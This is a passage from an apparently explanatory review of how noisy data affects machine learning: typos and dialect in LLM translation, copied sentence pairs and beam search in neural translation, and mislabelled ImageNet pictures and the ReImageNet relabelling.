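| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% (a gain) | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
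| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos harm the models' performance least in English and other languages written in the Latin alphabet. Gemma's results fit that conclusion fairly well, apart from Greek, but Qwen's performance fell slightly more in English than in Arabic. The Arabic figures are also less certain, because human judges did not find the simulated Arabic typos any more natural than random ones. In translation, typos did more damage when Gemma translated into English than from it.

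Larger models generally lost less. Gemma's average loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest version to 3.7% for the largest, which had about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Leading commercial models may do better, but Zhao and colleagues did not test them. Smaller projects also report isolated successes. For example, the model in *Lius* (2026), which translates into Kupang Malay, correctly handled the Indonesian word *kemudian* ("then") with its first letter missing.

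Dialect is a separate problem because a correctly spelled dialect word can still be unfamiliar to a model trained mainly on the standard language. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, tested LLMs on 16 varieties of Arabic, including Palestinian. Most translated dialect into English well, but many struggled to write it. When GPT-4.1-mini was asked to translate English sentences into Arabic without being told which dialect to use, its output scored 5.4 BLEU against Palestinian translations. Naming the dialect raised the score to 20.9. Jon and colleagues warn that the models may have seen the public test sentences during training, which would inflate the results.

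Translating directly between dialects also remains difficult. In *AlexandriaX 2026*, El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which systems translated short banking questions between varieties of Arabic. The best system scored 28.40 on a version of BLEU. Copying the question unchanged scored 12.81, because the varieties share many words.

These results suggest that a current LLM would be less likely than an older system to mistranslate a Palestinian greeting. But none of the tests combined dialect with misspellings or specifically checked translations of harmless words that resemble violent ones.

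### Training on misspelled text

An obvious remedy is to put spelling errors into the training data while leaving the correct translations unchanged. The model then learns that several spellings can have the same meaning. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with the model that built words from letters. Its BLEU scores for German were:

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
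| Clean | 34.79 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.87 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Mixture of scrambled words, keyboard errors and natural errors | 31.29 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on keyboard errors almost eliminated the damage from keyboard errors but did not help with natural ones. Training on natural errors helped with natural errors but not keyboard errors, and it lowered the score on clean text by nine points. Training on the mixture worked reasonably well on every kind of error but lowered the score by 3.5 points on clean German and 5.6 on clean French.

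Real misspellings often differ from random slips. In a sample of about 40 German errors, Belinkov and Bisk found that 34% reflected pronunciation, such as *Tud* for *Tut*, and 32% were missing letters. Their synthetic errors included neither type, but later experiments with a more balanced mixture of simple synthetic errors improved the translation of natural typos.

The score of 34.59 on natural errors may also overstate how well the model handles them. The German misspellings for training and testing came from the same list, which covered only 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. The model could have learned many of those misspellings without becoming better at handling new ones.

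Another option is to correct the input before translation. Belinkov and Bisk ran the misspelled texts through Google's spell checker and accepted its first suggestion each time. Google Translate's score rose from 18.6 to 25.0 for German, still well below its 38.7 on clean text. For Czech, the score fell from 12.3 to 11.2.

Both remedies can cause errors when a rare word is spelled correctly. Suppose the training data contain "slaughter them" 10,000 times and the greeting twice, and writers misspell the violent word as the greeting once in 1,000 uses. The greeting's spelling then appears 12 times, ten of them as a typo for the violent word. A model that learned those proportions would give the threat a probability of 83% and choose it whenever the context didn't favor either meaning. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how learning to correct typos could produce this kind of error.

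Similar spelling is weak evidence that two words mean the same thing. *Make Every Letter Count* (2025) tests whether LLMs can match Bavarian words to their standard German equivalents. The candidate pairs differ by an average of only 2.6 single-letter edits, but most are not matches.

For a word like the greeting, examples from the right dialect would help more than artificial typos. In another part of the competition that El Mekki and colleagues describe, systems translated English into 13 Arabic varieties, but the original training data contained no Libyan or Sudanese Arabic. One team added examples of those two dialects and used them only when translating into them. Its average score across all 13 varieties rose from 29.59 to 30.42, which implies an average gain of more than five points for those two. Another team added older collections of text from several dialects, but its results improved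 only for Libyan and Moroccan Arabic, and its overall score fell.

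## Copied sentences in translation training data

Nobody outside the Translation Bureau or Facebook can inspect the training data behind their errors, so outsiders can only guess at the causes. Researchers can instead add a known fault to an open corpus, train a translation system on it, and compare that system with one trained on clean text. Of the faults they tried, untranslated sentences did far more damage than any other.

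Programs build many parallel corpora by finding web pages that exist in two languages and pairing their sentences. Websites often leave menus and copyright notices untranslated, so some pairs have the same sentence on both sides, which researchers call copy noise. An English–French corpus might pair "All rights reserved" with *Tous droits réservés* from one site and with "All rights reserved" from another. The same input then has two answers, and the English one is an error, like a wrong label on a photograph.

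### How much damage the copies do

Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, worked with a German-to-English translator. Their clean corpus had about 83 million tokens in each language, from European Parliament debates, news commentary and EU press releases. They added faulty pairs equal to 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the clean corpus and trained a new model each time. The model trained on the clean corpus alone scored 27.2 BLEU. Some of the other scores were:

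| Pairs added to the clean corpus | 5% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| German sentences paired with themselves | 17.6 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| English sentences paired with themselves | 27.2 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| German sentences paired with the wrong English ones | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.3 |
| German sentences paired with French translations | 26.7 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| German sentences paired with scrambled English | 27.0 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
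| Unfiltered pairs from the web | 27.4 | 24.7 | 17.3 |

Adding five copied German sentences for every 100 clean pairs lowered the translation score by 9.6 points. With 20 copies for every 100 clean pairs, 60% of the model's outputs on the test were identical to the German input. Mismatched pairs, which researchers suspect of causing translations unrelated to the source, lowered the score by only 1.9 points even when there was one for every clean pair.

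English sentences paired with themselves did almost no harm. They teach the model to return English when it receives English, which doesn't matter if it only translates German. But German sentences paired with themselves contradicted the clean corpus. Khayrallah and Koehn had taken them from that corpus, so for the same German sentence, the model was trained to output both the English translation and the German original, and nothing in the sentence indicated which output to produce.

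The French pairs also gave German sentences a second kind of translation, but even when these pairs made up half the training data, only 6.7% of the test outputs were in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to the model using topic to separate the French pairs from the clean corpus. The French pairs came from a different collection, while the test sentences resembled the clean corpus. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the other results, where wrong translations did the most damage when their source sentences looked just like the ones with correct translations.

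Unfiltered web data did slightly more harm than the 5% of copies, but only when there was as much of it as clean data. At that amount, it lowered the score by 9.9 points, compared with 9.6 for the copies. Khayrallah and Koehn read 200 pairs from the unfiltered web corpus and found only 23% acceptable. Another 41% were mismatched, 10% had German on both sides, and 4% were untranslated copies. Adding as much web data as clean data would therefore add about four copies per 100 clean pairs, close to the five per 100 that caused the 9.6-point loss. Copies may explain much of the harm from web data, although the 4% figure is based on only eight pairs.

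Copied sentences barely affected an older statistical translator, which assembles sentences from short phrases using counts from the corpus. Adding 5% copies lowered its score from 24.0 to 23.8, while the unfiltered web data raised it to 25.2. The copies probably had little effect because the English version of each phrase remained far more common than the copied German one. To copy a whole sentence, the statistical translator would have had to choose the German version again at every phrase, whereas a neural translator tends to keep copying once it starts.

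### How a rare copy can win

Beam search keeps the few most probable partial translations at each step, and the beam is the number it keeps. With a beam of one, known as greedy search, the program takes the most probable word at each step. The program usually adjusts the scores of finished sentences for length, because each extra word makes the product of the probabilities smaller.

In a copied training pair, once the first few target words match the source, the next target word is almost certain to be the next source word. Several words may be suitable at each point in a real translation, and the model divides the probability among them.

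Here is an example with invented numbers. The model starts a copy with probability 0.02 and gives each further word of it a probability of 0.99. It starts a proper translation with probability 0.98, but even the best choice for each further word gets only 0.6, because many wordings are good. The probabilities of the two outputs then change as follows:

| Further words | Copy | Best translation |
|---:|---:|---:|
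| 0 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.127 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.00004 |

The copy becomes more probable than the best translation at the eighth additional word, and by the twentieth it is over 450 times as probable. Adjusting for length doesn't change their ranking, because the two outputs are equally long.

In the earlier "monitor" and "screen" example, the program always chose the more common answer. Here it chooses the copy, which has only a 2% share, because the other 98% is split among many translations that each have a smaller share. If it instead drew outputs at random in proportion to their shares, it would produce a translation about 98% of the time.

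Ott and colleagues measured this pattern in their English–French model. The probability that the model started its output with the first source word matched the share of copies in the training data. After three copied words, the model was almost certain to continue copying. They point out that even a model that has learned the proportions perfectly will rank the copy first if no single good translation is as common as the copy.

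### Why searching more widely makes it worse

The search can output a copy only if it keeps the copy long enough. Suppose each further word of a translation has two good options, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After three further words there are eight possible translations, all more probable than the copy, so a beam of five has already dropped it. A beam of 20 drops it at the fifth further word, when 26 translations rank above it. A beam of 27 still keeps it at that point, and three words later the copy ranks first. The wider search finds a more probable sentence, as it is meant to, but that sentence is a copy rather than a translation.

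Ott and colleagues found copies in between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in two widely used training sets, English–German and English–French. They counted a pair as a copy if at least half of the distinct words across its two sides appeared on both. In the English–French model's output, the share of copies rose with the width of the beam:

| Beam | Copies in the output |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% |
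| 10 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 3.5% |

These differences are small, and real copies are often menus or notices, which a model may learn to recognise. To isolate the effect of copying, Ott and colleagues took an English–German news corpus without copies and replaced randomly chosen translations with copies of the source sentences. Replacing 1% of them lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU with a beam width of 20. Replacing 10% more than halved the score at every beam width they tested except 1 (greedy search).

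A plot of the probability of sampled translations against their BLEU scores revealed the problem. For one sentence, about a television series, a cluster of outputs had very high probabilities but extremely low BLEU scores. In these outputs, the model had copied the English almost word for word.

Copied sentences in the training data offered a new explanation for why translation quality fell when the beam was too wide, a problem Koehn and Knowles had reported in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They found that the best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. On 500 English–French test sentences, Ott and colleagues' model scored 41.6 BLEU with a beam of 5 and 33.5 with a beam of 200.

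Copied sentences can't fully explain the decline. Many researchers blame a bias towards short sentences, according to *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020). In an example from the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the model preferred a German sentence calling a man a former councillor to a longer one that also named his party, the Tories. The shorter sentence left out part of the source, but each extra word lowers a sentence's score. Cohen and Beck, cited in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019), found the same decline in systems that write captions for pictures, where there is no source sentence to copy.

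Beam search is still common, usually with narrow beams. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested beams of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model for about 200 languages. The widest beam improved translation from English into roughly half of the 124 target languages. They left out very wide beams because of the earlier findings, so their results don't contradict those findings. *Salute the Classic* (2024) tested an LLM trained further on 100,000 German–English pairs. Wider beams brought the LLM's wording closer to the human translations but barely changed how well it matched their meaning.

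### Cleaning the corpus or changing the search

The most direct remedy is to remove copies before training. Ott and colleagues trained a scoring model on a small, clean corpus and used it to discard low-scoring pairs from a larger one, reducing it from 5.9 million pairs to 4 million. They also changed the search to reject any finished output that shares at least half its words with the source. Each method greatly reduced the loss from wide beams. Using both gave the best result, 0.5 BLEU above the original system.

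Cohen and Beck proposed a more general rule, which limits how much less probable a chosen word may be than the most probable word at that step. In the invented example, the rule would block the copy at its first word, which has a probability of 0.02, compared with 0.98 for the most probable word. A strict limit could also block a good translation that begins in an unusual way.

Another method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws perhaps 100 outputs at random, compares each with all the others and returns the one most similar to the rest, instead of looking for the single most probable sentence. Suppose 98 outputs are translations and two are copies, and similarity averages 0.5 between two translations, 0.05 between a copy and a translation, and 1 between the two copies. Each translation then has an average similarity of about 0.49 to the other outputs, and each copy only 0.06, so the program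 returns a translation. With these invented figures, copies would have to make up about a third of the outputs before the program returned one.

*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) tested this method on Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, beam search with a beam of five produced copies around 50% of the time. Minimum Bayes risk decoding reduced this to below 10%. For Arabic–German, it scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search when copies made up between 5% and 25% of the training data. On ordinary test sentences without added copies, it did not outperform beam search, and it has to generate many more outputs. Müller and Sennrich acknowledge that their test was artificial, because developers can easily remove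 copies from a corpus.

Filtering is now a routine step in building large corpora. The HPLT project, which collects web text in many languages, uses a program called Bicleaner AI to judge whether two sentences are translations of each other, and then removes duplicates. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) gives the number of pairs left after each step:

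| Language paired with English | Before filtering | After filtering | After removing duplicates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sinhala | 929,844 | 450,122 | 273,430 |
| Tamil | 3,859,610 | 1,759,372 | 1,111,471 |
| Urdu | 3,866,815 | 2,200,602 | 1,399,893 |

The project's next release, *HPLT 3.0* (2025), followed the same steps. The counts don't separate copies from other bad pairs, so they don't show how common copies still are on the web.

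Some projects also check the language of each sentence. *ReMova* (2026) describes a set of filters for English–Belarusian data that runs a language identifier on both sides, which should catch an English sentence in the Belarusian column. Khayrallah and Koehn warn that such identifiers work poorly on short sentences. Identical pairs are easy to find, but some are correct, since many country names are spelled the same in two languages. Near-copies are harder to judge, because a sentence made up mostly of names may share half its words with a good translation.

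### Untranslated text from LLMs

LLM translators still return text in the wrong language. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) used a language detector to check translations from English and found two common faults: output in a third language and output that repeated the English. One LLM-based translator, LLaMAX, failed on more than 99% of sentences into Turkish and Japanese, and another, GemmaX2, failed on over 70% into Japanese, Czech and Turkish. These rates combine the two faults, so the share of copies is unknown. Failures on nearly every sentence look more like a model not following the language instruction than a search selecting a rare copy.

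*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison across 100 translation directions that found a similar difference between LLMs and dedicated translators. The LLMs' serious failures were mostly wrong-language output, extra text and failed attempts to translate.

LLMs can also leave single words untranslated. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 models and Google's Gemma 3 models to translate between invented languages. Each prompt contained a complete grammar and word list, so the model had to apply the rules instead of recalling a language from training. In one example, the source sentence was *sirlob rofxew livhuj*. The word list translates these words as *zatpuj*, *tuvrol* and *vacfaq*, and the grammar reverses their order, so the correct answer is *vacfaq tuvrol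 zatpuj*. The answer *vacfaq rofxew zatpuj* would contain a leaked source word, *rofxew*.

GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars grew. Its most frequent errors included leaving source words in the translation, choosing the wrong word from the target language, and omitting words. In one case, it put the Latin-script source word *nnofgonpaneh* into a sentence that should have been entirely in Cyrillic.

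Copied pairs in those languages can't have caused the leaks, because Petty and colleagues invented the vocabularies for the test. Training on other text may have given GPT-5 a general tendency to copy, but Petty and colleagues think the main difficulty was applying a large set of rules correctly over a long sentence. The invented languages also matched words one to one, and the prompts included no example translations, so the results give little idea of how often GPT-5 would leave an English word in a French letter.

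A model that copies a source sentence has failed to translate it, but it hasn't added facts or given any word a wrong meaning. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) still counts this failure as a hallucination because its definition covers any output that doesn't follow the instruction to translate. When checking for untranslated text, an evaluator is told to flag only words that should have been translated, so leaving "Berlin" unchanged doesn't count as an error.

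## ImageNet: photographs with one label and several right answers

Khayrallah and Koehn knew which sentence pairs were faulty because they had added the faults themselves. In image recognition, researchers can look for faults that were there from the start, because the field's best-known collection of labelled pictures, ImageNet-1k, is public. Its makers prepared it for a 2012 image-recognition competition. It sorts photographs into 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and places, and has over a million pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The test labels are secret, so researchers usually report results on the validation set. Their standard measure, top-1 accuracy, is the share of pictures for which a classifier's first choice matches the picture's single label.

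### How a search term became a label

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and gives each group a short definition. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the pictures got their labels. Programs collected images from Flickr and general web searches and gave each one a provisional label based on the text that came with it. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then confirmed whether the picture contained that object, but were not offered alternatives such as a similar class.

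Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) report in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the instructions also told workers to ignore everything else in the picture. A worker shown a cluttered desk and the label "computer mouse" would correctly answer yes, but would also have answered yes to "desk" or "printer". Kisel and colleagues show a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the search query typically determined the label, and that the label often doesn't name the most prominent object.

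The clearest evidence comes from duplicates. Kisel and colleagues found 5,836 pictures in the training set that had at least one exact copy there, and the copies usually had different labels. A classifier trained on them receives the same input with two answers, like the translator trained on copied sentences. In the validation set, 797 pictures have an exact copy in the training set, always with a different label.

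EfficientNetV2 learned from ImageNet's labels, whereas OpenCLIP learned to match pictures with text and had no training on those labels. EfficientNetV2 scored 85.56% on the whole validation set and OpenCLIP scored 84.61%. Without the 797 duplicates, the scores rose to 86.51% and 85.27%. These figures imply that EfficientNetV2 matched the label on only about 27% of the duplicates, compared with about 44% for OpenCLIP. EfficientNetV2 had trained on the same photographs and probably did worse because it had learned the other label.

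### What a single label leaves out

Many pictures contain several objects. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for sports cars and car wheels, but almost all photographs of sports cars also show wheels.

Some classes are near-synonyms. WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer small enough to use in your lap and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer", and most people now use the two words interchangeably. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training pictures labelled "laptop", it classified 35.8% of them as laptops and 44.6% as notebooks. ImageNet also has separate classes for monitors and screens, so the dispute in the earlier example of 100 photographs can occur in practice.

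Other classes overlap because one contains another. Every bathtub is a tub, but "bathtub" and "tub" are separate classes. An elephant with tusks fits both the class for its species and the class "tusker".

Animals cause a different problem, because the workers often couldn't tell similar species apart. Kisel and colleagues had an expert recheck the validation pictures for four members of the weasel family. The labels were correct for 68% of the pictures in the mink class, 44% in weasel, 32% in polecat and 2% (one of 50) in black-footed ferret. In the black-footed ferret class, 80% of the pictures showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) found in *Bugs in the Data* that 12.3% of validation labels across all wildlife classes were wrong.

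Some labeling mistakes are also obvious to non-experts. The class "tiger cat" is meant for striped domestic cats but includes many tigers, even though tigers have their own class. OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of the "tiger cat" training pictures as tigers and 6.9% as tiger cats. A web search for "tiger cat" would plausibly return both animals, so collecting more pictures the same way would add more tigers.

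Occasionally the picture itself is ambiguous. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin. The beach in one suggests sunscreen and the festival crowd in the other suggests body paint, but the cream in each picture could be either.

### Relabelling all 50,000 validation pictures

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues released ReImageNet, which relabels the whole validation set. They trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, none of them an expert in wildlife or similar specialised subjects. The annotators worked in almost the opposite order from the Mechanical Turk workers. They first looked through the pictures in a class and wrote a definition that fitted what they saw. Then they drew a box around each object that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes.

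To make this manageable, the researchers divided the classes into 97 groups of related things. Software suggested up to five boxes per picture and showed OpenCLIP's 20 most likely classes with example images. The researchers also gave the same pictures to several annotators, usually without telling them, to check whether they agreed.

The annotators initially labelled every object they could find. This made the results depend on how far each person zoomed in, so the researchers changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out when someone first looks at the picture. The counts below come from their results:

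| What the annotators found | Pictures | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| One valid class, matching the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label was wrong for 6,036 pictures, or about 12%, and 33.3% of pictures had several valid labels. Only 57.4% fit the assumption behind top-1 accuracy, that each picture has one right answer and the label gives it.

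The new labels contain errors too. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group, describes an earlier round that covered 625 classes. Annotators rechecked difficult pictures on which their labels differed from the answer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In about half of these cases, they replaced their label with GPT-4o's or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues are still checking all the pictures a second time, but they expect only minor changes.

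Relabellings of ImageNet do not always agree on which original labels are wrong. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) produced an earlier set of labels, called ReaL, for the same 50,000 pictures. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of pictures. Excluding pictures that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about, Guo found that 15.7% of the original labels are wrong according to ReaL and 11.1% according to ReImageNet.

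### Why earlier projects found fewer pictures with several labels

ReImageNet's rate of 33.3% is higher than the 11.0% to 21.6% that Volkov and colleagues calculate for four earlier projects. They attribute the difference to their original instruction to label everything. ReaL, which has a rate of 14.9%, was also limited by its method, because its raters only accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed and couldn't add an object that every model had missed.

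Some of the difference comes from what counts as a second label. In ReImageNet, a picture of a single object can have several valid labels. ReImageNet automatically adds "mushroom" to every picture of an agaric, a type of mushroom, and its annotators label a woollen cardigan as both "cardigan" and "wool".

The share of pictures with several labels depends on the annotators' rules as much as on the photographs, and the choice of pictures also matters. In the round that covered 625 classes, the share was 37.9%. That round left out most wild animals, which people often photograph alone. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) gets about 16% from the ReaL labels by excluding pictures with no valid ReaL class. It also cites a 30.0% estimate by Shankar and colleagues, who labelled a random sample of 1,000 pictures by hand.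 That estimate is close to ReImageNet's figure, but the larger set of labels from Shankar's group gives 18.3% in Volkov and colleagues' comparison.

### What the corrected labels do to the scores

To score classifiers on the new labels, Volkov and colleagues left out the pictures with no valid class and counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid label. They treated near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook" as the same answer. The models they tested included multimodal models, which are language models that also take pictures as input:

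| Model | How it learned to name the pictures | Original labels | Corrected labels | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | General multimodal training | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | General multimodal training | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Matching pictures with text | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
| DINOv3 | Comparison with labelled ImageNet training pictures | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 |
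| EVA-02 | Training on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

The corrections reduced EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 from 18.8 points to 13.7, so the original labels accounted for roughly a quarter of the gap.

EVA-02's gain of 0.05 points amounts to only 24 pictures, because much larger gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Among the 4,150 pictures that contain an ImageNet object but have a wrong original label, EVA-02 named a valid class in about 1,400. The old scoring counted all of those answers as errors, and they made up a third of EVA-02's supposed mistakes. For the overall gain to be so small, EVA-02 must also have lost credit on at least 1,370 pictures, where it had given an original label that ReImageNet's annotators rejected.

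GPT-5.4's score on the original labels was also low partly because a multimodal model writes its answer as text, which the researchers then have to match to one of the 1,000 classes. In the 2026 study, Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full list of classes and told it to choose one, but 5.3% of its answers were not on the list. The rate was 16.4% for pictures that contained no ImageNet object. When no class on the list fits, an accurate description has to come from outside it, though researchers often call off-list answers hallucinations.

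### Whether classifiers learn the labelling habits

One explanation for the pattern in the scores is that a classifier trained on ImageNet learns how its labels were assigned, including the mistakes. For example, it might learn to label some tigers "tiger cat". Those answers would be marked wrong once the labels were corrected, and a model trained on other data would have fewer of them.

Volkov and colleagues say more cautiously that models less reliant on labelled training data are more sensitive to label quality. Kisel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the more a model relies on the training data, the less it gains from relabelling. Both statements describe the pattern without explaining how it arises. EVA-02 could also have gained little because it made few errors to begin with.

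Comparing SigLIP 2 with DINOv3 helps rule out that simpler explanation. They had almost the same score on the original labels, 86.74% and 86.49%, but correcting the labels raised SigLIP 2's score by nearly twice as much as DINOv3's. DINOv3 classified each picture by finding the most similar ImageNet training pictures and using their labels.

The 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues allows a more direct test. In the 625 classes it covers, 2,972 pictures contain an ImageNet object but not the one named by the original label. The study reports how often each model was right under the old labels, under the new labels from that earlier round and under both. Subtracting these figures shows how often a model gave an original label that the annotators had rejected:

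| Model | Uses ImageNet training labels | Gave the rejected label | Gave a label the annotators accepted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| EVA-02 | Yes | 61% | 28% |
| DINOv3, using labelled training pictures | Yes | 54% | 28% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | No | 48% | 34% |
| DINOv3, guided by text | No | 44% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | Not known | 38% | 38% |

The two DINOv3 rows are the most informative. With ImageNet's training labels, DINOv3 gave the rejected label about twice as often as a valid one, while the text-guided version gave the rejected label only slightly more often than a valid one. The two versions differ in size, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

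But learned habits can't explain every match with a rejected label, because SigLIP 2, which wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, gave the rejected label for nearly half of these pictures. Some species look so alike that a person and a model can make the same mistake independently, and in some cases the original label may be right and the new one wrong. The annotators also saw OpenCLIP's suggestions while they worked, which may have biased the new labels towards the answers of similar models.

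Every validation picture in ImageNet's "canoe" class shows a kayak, and ImageNet has no kayak class. In a 2024 study by Kisel and colleagues, OpenCLIP classified 48% of these pictures correctly when the class was named "canoe" and 100% when they renamed it "kayak". The pictures and the model were the same, so the low score came entirely from the name. A classifier trained on ImageNet has less trouble with the name because its training pictures for "canoe" include many kayaks.

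Learned errors also affect attempts to clean the labels automatically. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, used two leading ImageNet classifiers to flag pictures for which neither predicted the original label. A pair of EVA-02 models then scored 96.3% on the cleaned labels, up from 90.1% on the original ones. ReImageNet barely changed EVA-02's score, partly because the two methods catch different errors. If a classifier has learned to reproduce a wrong label, its prediction agrees with that label and the picture isn't flagged. This kind of cleaning therefore finds wrong labels that lower a classifier's score but misses many that raise it. Some of the flags were also wrong. When people checked pictures that this method had flagged but an older one had not, they found a real problem with the label in about two-thirds of them.

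The evidence supports the idea that classifiers learn ImageNet's labelling habits, but it doesn't show how much of EVA-02's result those habits explain. The most direct test would be to train the same network once on the original training labels and once on corrected ones, then score both versions on ReImageNet. That would require corrected training labels, which ReImageNet doesn't provide because it covers only the validation pictures.

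### What is known about the training labels

If the training labels had the same 12% error rate as the validation labels, more than 120,000 of them would be wrong. Nobody has checked the whole training set by hand, so this is only a rough estimate.

The available checks suggest that the training and validation labels have similar problems. Kisel and colleagues identified 151 classes that overlap or are easily confused. OpenCLIP's predictions matched 75.4% of the training labels in these classes and 88.0% in the others. In the validation set, the figures were 73.5% and 86.6%. They also found many wrong training labels in the four weasel-family classes.

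In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) used a model's predictions to flag suspicious training labels and had people examine 500 of them. In 58% of cases, the picture had several valid labels, belonged to overlapping classes or was mislabelled. That figure covers only flagged pictures, so it isn't an error rate for the training set. They also retrained a classifier after removing flagged pictures, but they measured its accuracy on the original validation labels, where a classifier scores higher if it has learned the same mistakes.

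ReImageNet's results for a class don't necessarily hold for the training pictures in that class. The validation pictures were collected up to three years after the training pictures, and the contents of some classes had changed. The "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation pictures show the same building in Buenos Aires, while the training pictures show a much wider range of planetariums.

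### Errors in test sets built from ImageNet

Researchers have built many other test sets from ImageNet's pictures or its list of classes. ImageNetV2, for example, contains 10,000 new pictures collected by nearly the same procedure. Anzaku and colleagues tested 315 classifiers on it and found their top-1 accuracy about 6 to 14 points lower than on the original validation set. When they accepted any valid label, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 classifiers it was below one point.

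They attribute much of the original gap to ImageNetV2 having a larger share of pictures with several valid labels, about 48% compared with 16% in ImageNet. But different projects labelled the two sets, and ReImageNet has since found twice as many such pictures in the original ImageNet validation set. Shankar and colleagues, who labelled samples from both sets, estimated 34.4% for ImageNetV2 and 30.0% for ImageNet. If the ImageNetV2 labellers accepted more labels per picture, counting all of those labels as correct would shrink the gap even if the pictures were no different.

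Other test sets keep only the pictures that existing classifiers get wrong, to make the test harder. Guo tested how this affects label quality by running 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels on the validation set. All 66 failed on 1,892 pictures. According to ReImageNet, 61% of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set.

This happens because mislabelled pictures pass the selection far more often than correctly labelled ones. Guo's figures imply that for about one in five mislabelled pictures, no classifier gave the original label, compared with about one in 60 correctly labelled pictures. For the other four-fifths, at least one classifier gave the original, wrong label, which fits the idea that classifiers learn such labels.

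For 71% of the pictures on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong, at least one classifier had named an object that was in the picture. Only 11% were the kind of picture a harder test is meant to collect, with a single, correctly labelled object and no classifier able to name anything in the picture.

ImageNet-Hard is a test set of 10,980 pictures that a model called CLIP couldn't classify in any of 324 zoomed views. About half came from ImageNet, and Guo matched 5,464 of these to pictures with clear ReImageNet labels. For 32% of the matched pictures, none of ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers was correct. For the rest of the test set, Guo relied on one annotator, who judged 41% of the labels wrong in a sample of 143 pictures.

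ImageNet-A began with a similar selection of pictures that classifiers got wrong, but people then picked out clear photographs of single objects. Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 433 of its 7,500 labels, or 5.8%, are wrong. They compared the labels with answers on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agreed, and assumed that the two models are as reliable on these unusual pictures as on ordinary ones. Guo's annotator found wrong labels on 14 of 140 pictures, or 10% (5% to 16% allowing for the margin of error). That is consistent with Volkov's estimate, but no higher than the rate for ImageNet itself. Two AI judges that Guo also tried found only one of those 14 wrong labels.

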